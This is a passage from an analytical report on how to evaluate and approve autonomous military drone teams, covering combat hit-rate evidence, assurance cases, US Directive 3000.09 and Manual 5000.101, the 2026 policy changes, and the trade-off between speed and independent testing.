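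All of these hit rates are for drones with human pilots. With some newer drones, a person chooses the target and the drone flies the last stretch itself, which helps when jamming cuts the video link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An improvement is believable, but this isn't a controlled comparison, and crews may save the better drones for better targets. The figures also cover only one automated step in an attack, so they don't show how well a team of machines would divide up a mission.

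Real teamwork between drones is rarer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used drone-coordination software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. This shows the software is usable in combat, but measuring how much the coordination helped would require records of failures and losses, and a comparable group of piloted drones.

Countermeasures can make any of these figures obsolete, and the early 2025 ones are now nearly two years old. Jamming lowers the hit rate of radio-controlled drones, so both armies also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. A hit rate for one type is a poor guide to the other. Reliably detecting a drop from 40 to 30 percent takes about 360 flights before the change and 360 after it, by the formula used earlier for choosing the number of runs. A team that flies ten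 times a day would need 36 days for each set, and the opponent may have changed its equipment again by then. Pooling data from many teams is faster, but it mixes different sectors, pilots and drones. Every hit rate in a simulator should therefore be labelled with its date, place and drone type.

### Which claims combat records can test

Input probabilities are the easiest to check if the records include attempts as well as successes. At 73 Easting, US crews hit with 182 of 215 shots, or 85 percent, with a Wilson interval of 79 to 89 percent if the shots were independent. This gives a fairly precise hit rate, though the same battle provides almost no precise information about average losses. But the rate applies to skilled crews shooting at exposed and often unready targets in a desert.

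We can also check a simulation against broad patterns. If drones cause most of the equipment losses in a war but hardly any in a simulation of it, something is probably wrong with the simulation. Something is probably also wrong if the opponent's skill makes no difference. These checks can expose a bad model, but many different models will pass them.

Total losses are the hardest result to test because the simulation has to use the real battle's plan, opponent and end conditions, and each battle gives only one total. A simulation would deserve some trust for similar forces if it reproduced the losses in many battles that its builders hadn't used to tune it. No public set of records from battles between autonomous teams exists for such a test, so forecasts of these teams' total losses remain unvalidated.

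## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to field a system

Officials deciding whether to field autonomous teams usually rely on a report someone else wrote, so they first have to judge the report.

### What a report has to state

| What the report should state | What the reader can then check |
|---|---|
| The decision at stake and the exact software version | Whether the results apply to what the army would field |
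| The scenarios, how the evaluators chose them, and which ones they held out | Whether the team faced anything new |
| The opponents, including those the team trained against | Whether the team can do the task or only beat a familiar opponent |
| The definitions of a loss, a casualty and a completed mission, and when the evaluators fixed them | Whether anyone could have picked a flattering definition |
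| Raw counts for each scenario, with people and machines separate | Whether the ratios and scores are right |
| The number of independent runs, the intervals, and the effect of doubtful inputs | Whether chance or a bad guess could explain the result |
| The live evidence for the simulator, and the use for which officials accredited it | Whether the simulated losses mean anything outside the simulator |
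| Known failures, including those the developers have fixed | Whether anyone looked for failures, and which runs came before a fix |

The reader can ask for missing raw counts, provided the evaluators kept their logs. If the evaluators never logged the events that a definition depends on, they will need to do new runs. An empty list of known failures is also a bad sign, because a serious search for failures in a complex system nearly always finds some.

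Published claims can fall far short of this list. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) quotes the US company Anduril describing its Altius drones as working in teams under a single human operator. The description doesn't give the number of drones, the opponent, the length of the mission or how often the operator missed a fault.

The operator's role is also unclear. Anduril has marketed the drones as supervised by an operator who can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. If each decision takes 30 seconds and each drone finds a possible target every five minutes, one person can keep up with ten drones at most, with no time left for anything else. A supervisor who steps in only when something goes wrong would have a different limit. An official who buys the drones because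 of the marketing needs to know which role the operator will have and how many drones one operator can handle.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case states what the results show as a whole, which even a complete report leaves readers to work out. It is an argument that starts with one main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and links each smaller claim to its evidence and assumptions.

Suppose the main claim is that one version of a team, under one supervisor, can guard a river crossing by day within the limits on force and with fewer friendly losses than the crewed unit. The claim is deliberately narrow, so officials can accept it and still refuse to use the team at night.

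| Smaller claim | Main evidence | What simulated missions add |
|---|---|---|
| The team holds the crossing against a capable opponent | Simulated missions and a few live ones | Most of the evidence |
| The simulator is accurate enough for this comparison | Live missions that nobody used to tune it | Nothing, because this claim is about the simulator |
| The supervisor can stop the team in time | Trials with real supervisors and planted faults | Situations too dangerous to stage |
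| The team recognises people who surrender | Sensor tests with real people | Rare combinations of conditions |
| The army will notice if performance changes after fielding | A monitoring plan, and staff to carry it out | Very little |

Extra simulated runs can contribute only so much, because their results apply in the field only if the simulator reproduces the faults that matter. Suppose 3,000 independent simulated missions produce no unlawful attack, so the simulator's true rate is probably below one in a thousand missions. Officials also see a 10 percent chance that the simulator can't reproduce the fault that would cause such attacks, in which case the real rate could be one in 50. Using the worst figure in each case, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029.

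| Evidence | Unlawful attacks per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|
| 3,000 simulated missions | 2.90 |
| 30,000 simulated missions, still with no attack | 2.09 |
| 3,000 simulated missions, and live tests that halve the doubt about the simulator | 1.95 |

The live tests in this example achieve more than an extra 27,000 simulated missions would. The 10 percent figure is a judgement, but writing it down at least lets other people dispute it.

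The main weakness of an assurance case is that its writers usually want the system to pass. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed the danger, partly because the people producing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. Someone independent should therefore try to refute each step of the argument, and the case should list any unanswered objections.

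### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It sets conditions for testing and approval. It doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system, as a Pentagon official stressed to reporters, including Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive covers weapons, so it doesn't apply to a team of unarmed scouts, even if other units attack what the scouts report. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That makes sense for an autonomous team, because its most important decisions may not be made by any one machine.

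Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that a system works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. The system must also finish each engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask a person. It must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. These requirements apply however the department buys the system.

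Tests against one scripted opponent would hardly meet the first condition. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, so readers can't determine from it alone whether 300 runs are enough. It instead makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The directive requires tests of whether the AI is robust and whether developers can quickly reprogram it, but leaves the detailed procedures to other documents. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only partly right in reporting that the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI.

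Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible adversary actions | Tests have assessed the system in those conditions and shown that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
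| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the system, its training and its doctrine confirm it |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

Some systems are exempt from this review but still need the testing. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected, and some supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or vessels by engaging objects rather than people.

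The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces legislative text on giving notice of such waivers. The duty to test remains, but a waiver removes the review in which senior officials check that the tests happened.

The directive requires a new review if an approved system's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. It doesn't define "substantially", which makes the rule hard to apply to a learned team because a little retraining can change its behaviour a lot. Evaluators can rerun a fixed set of scenarios on each new version and report which outcomes changed.

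A team's classification as semi-autonomous or autonomous can also change during a mission. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive excludes broad classes, such as every tank of one model, from its definition of a specific group, but it doesn't settle whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks from the formation. Evaluators should include such a change in their scenarios, because a team that keeps searching is arguably selecting its own targets and would then need the senior review.

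### Manual 5000.101 and learned teams

Simulated missions alone aren't enough under the wording of the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 of December 2024, which also contains the rules on held-out test data described earlier. Testers must combine the live system with simulation to explore failures and degraded conditions safely, and any simulation they need to complement live data must be verified, validated and accredited.

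Test plans must also state when and how often developers train each model, including during testing, and which data are real and which are synthetic. The wider test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes after fielding that require more testing.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI, so it does not cover a planner like COA-GPT. The department promises to update the manual when test procedures for these types mature, but gives no date.

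An armed team that the manual doesn't cover must still meet Directive 3000.09, but the evidence about it may be uneven. Suppose each drone has one program that learned to recognise vehicles from labelled pictures and another that learned by trial and error how to work with the other drones. The manual covers only the first, so developers could document vehicle recognition thoroughly and offer nothing comparable about the team's decisions, which affect the losses more.

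Evaluators don't have to wait for the update, because many of the manual's requirements have a fairly obvious counterpart:

| Requirement in the manual | Possible counterpart for a team that learned in a simulator |
|---|---|
| Describe the training data | Describe the simulator's version and settings, the practice opponents and the rewards |
| Allow for different models from the same training data | Train the team several times and test each version |
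| Distinguish real from synthetic data | Distinguish live from simulated practice |
| Withhold independent test data from developers | Withhold some scenarios and opponents |
| Detect changes in incoming data after fielding | Also detect changes in how opponents and the team behave |

The evaluation in the second row is the most expensive. If an army skips it because it will field only one trained version, it has to repeat the evaluation when it retrains the team.

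### British, NATO and other wording

Governments disagree about how to describe the human role, and an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares their wording. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, refers to appropriate human oversight, while wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control. NATO's principles require appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement to an international group of experts.

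The differences between these phrases could matter, because a person who only watches might count as exercising oversight, while control suggests that the person can change the outcome. None of the phrases gives evaluators a number to meet. Instead of merely declaring the human role "appropriate", a report that is useful under all of them will state what the supervisors did, how many planted faults they caught and how quickly the team stopped.

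### The 2026 rewrite

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. In early December there was no public sign of a new directive, so the 2023 version is probably still in force, although the department may have issued an unpublished replacement.

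The memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. These methods could fill the gap for learned teams, but White House officials review them first, and the memorandum calls for publishing them only "where appropriate".

In a letter to the department, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day deadline allowed enough time to analyze the risks to US troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Just Security argues for tighter definitions but says an overhaul is unnecessary.

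Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the defence policy bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June. The bill would write the existing review process into law and require systems to work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. The department's directive already requires such tests, but the department can change the directive without an act of Congress.

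The Senate text would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record may be the most useful part of the text for evaluators, because rare failures are hard to measure with simulated missions. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang called the Senate text's path to final passage uncertain, so anyone relying on it should check the final act.

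The Senate committee gave the job of checking these systems to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds, though Congress decides the final amount.

### Speed and independence

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut civilian jobs and any functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that the cuts included staff who assess individual weapons. GAO warns that the office will struggle to oversee testing effectively if the staff shortage continues.

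According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office's oversight list in February 2026 included 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route. The staff cuts may not fully explain this low share, since GAO describes several factors behind the office's decision to shorten its list.

Hegseth argues for faster fielding on the grounds that military AI is a race and that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" (quoted in NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The White House memorandum similarly states that "undue bureaucracy" slowed adoption while competitors deployed their own systems. The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term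 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

If the new team would lose fewer people than the crewed unit, soldiers will die unnecessarily while officials wait for more evidence. Countermeasures also change so quickly that a long test may evaluate the team against ones the adversary no longer uses.

In a December 2025 audit, GAO noted that weapons programmes cite problems found in testing as one cause of delay. But those problems existed before the tests, and without testing, soldiers might have discovered them in combat. GAO suggests making testing proactive, which could save time without weakening the checks.

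The case for independent testers is that the people who build or buy a system have reasons to want it to pass. Just Security points out that contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. An independent office can insist on a harder opponent or publish an unwelcome result. If Hegseth is right about the race, that is a reason to give the testers enough staff to work quickly.

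Whether to field or test a team first depends heavily on how soon the army would notice a serious flaw. Suppose a test takes three months and would find any such flaw. There is an 80 percent chance that the team works and prevents 2 friendly losses a month, and a 20 percent chance that a flaw makes it add 10 a month. Over those three months, fielding the team immediately prevents an average of 0.8 × 2 × 3, or 4.8, losses, before counting any that a flaw adds. If the army would notice a flaw and withdraw the team after one month, the flaw adds an average of 0.2 × 10 × 1, or 2, losses, so fielding first is better. If nobody would notice for three months, it adds an average of 6, and testing first is better. The break-even point is 2.4 months, and including possible civilian harm from a flaw would make it shorter.

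The argument for speed therefore holds only if systems are monitored well after fielding. NPR describes a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials working on 10 military AI projects. Three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The sample is small, from more than 300 projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. But until those three officials know, they can't assume that the army would catch a flaw in time to make fielding first the better choice.
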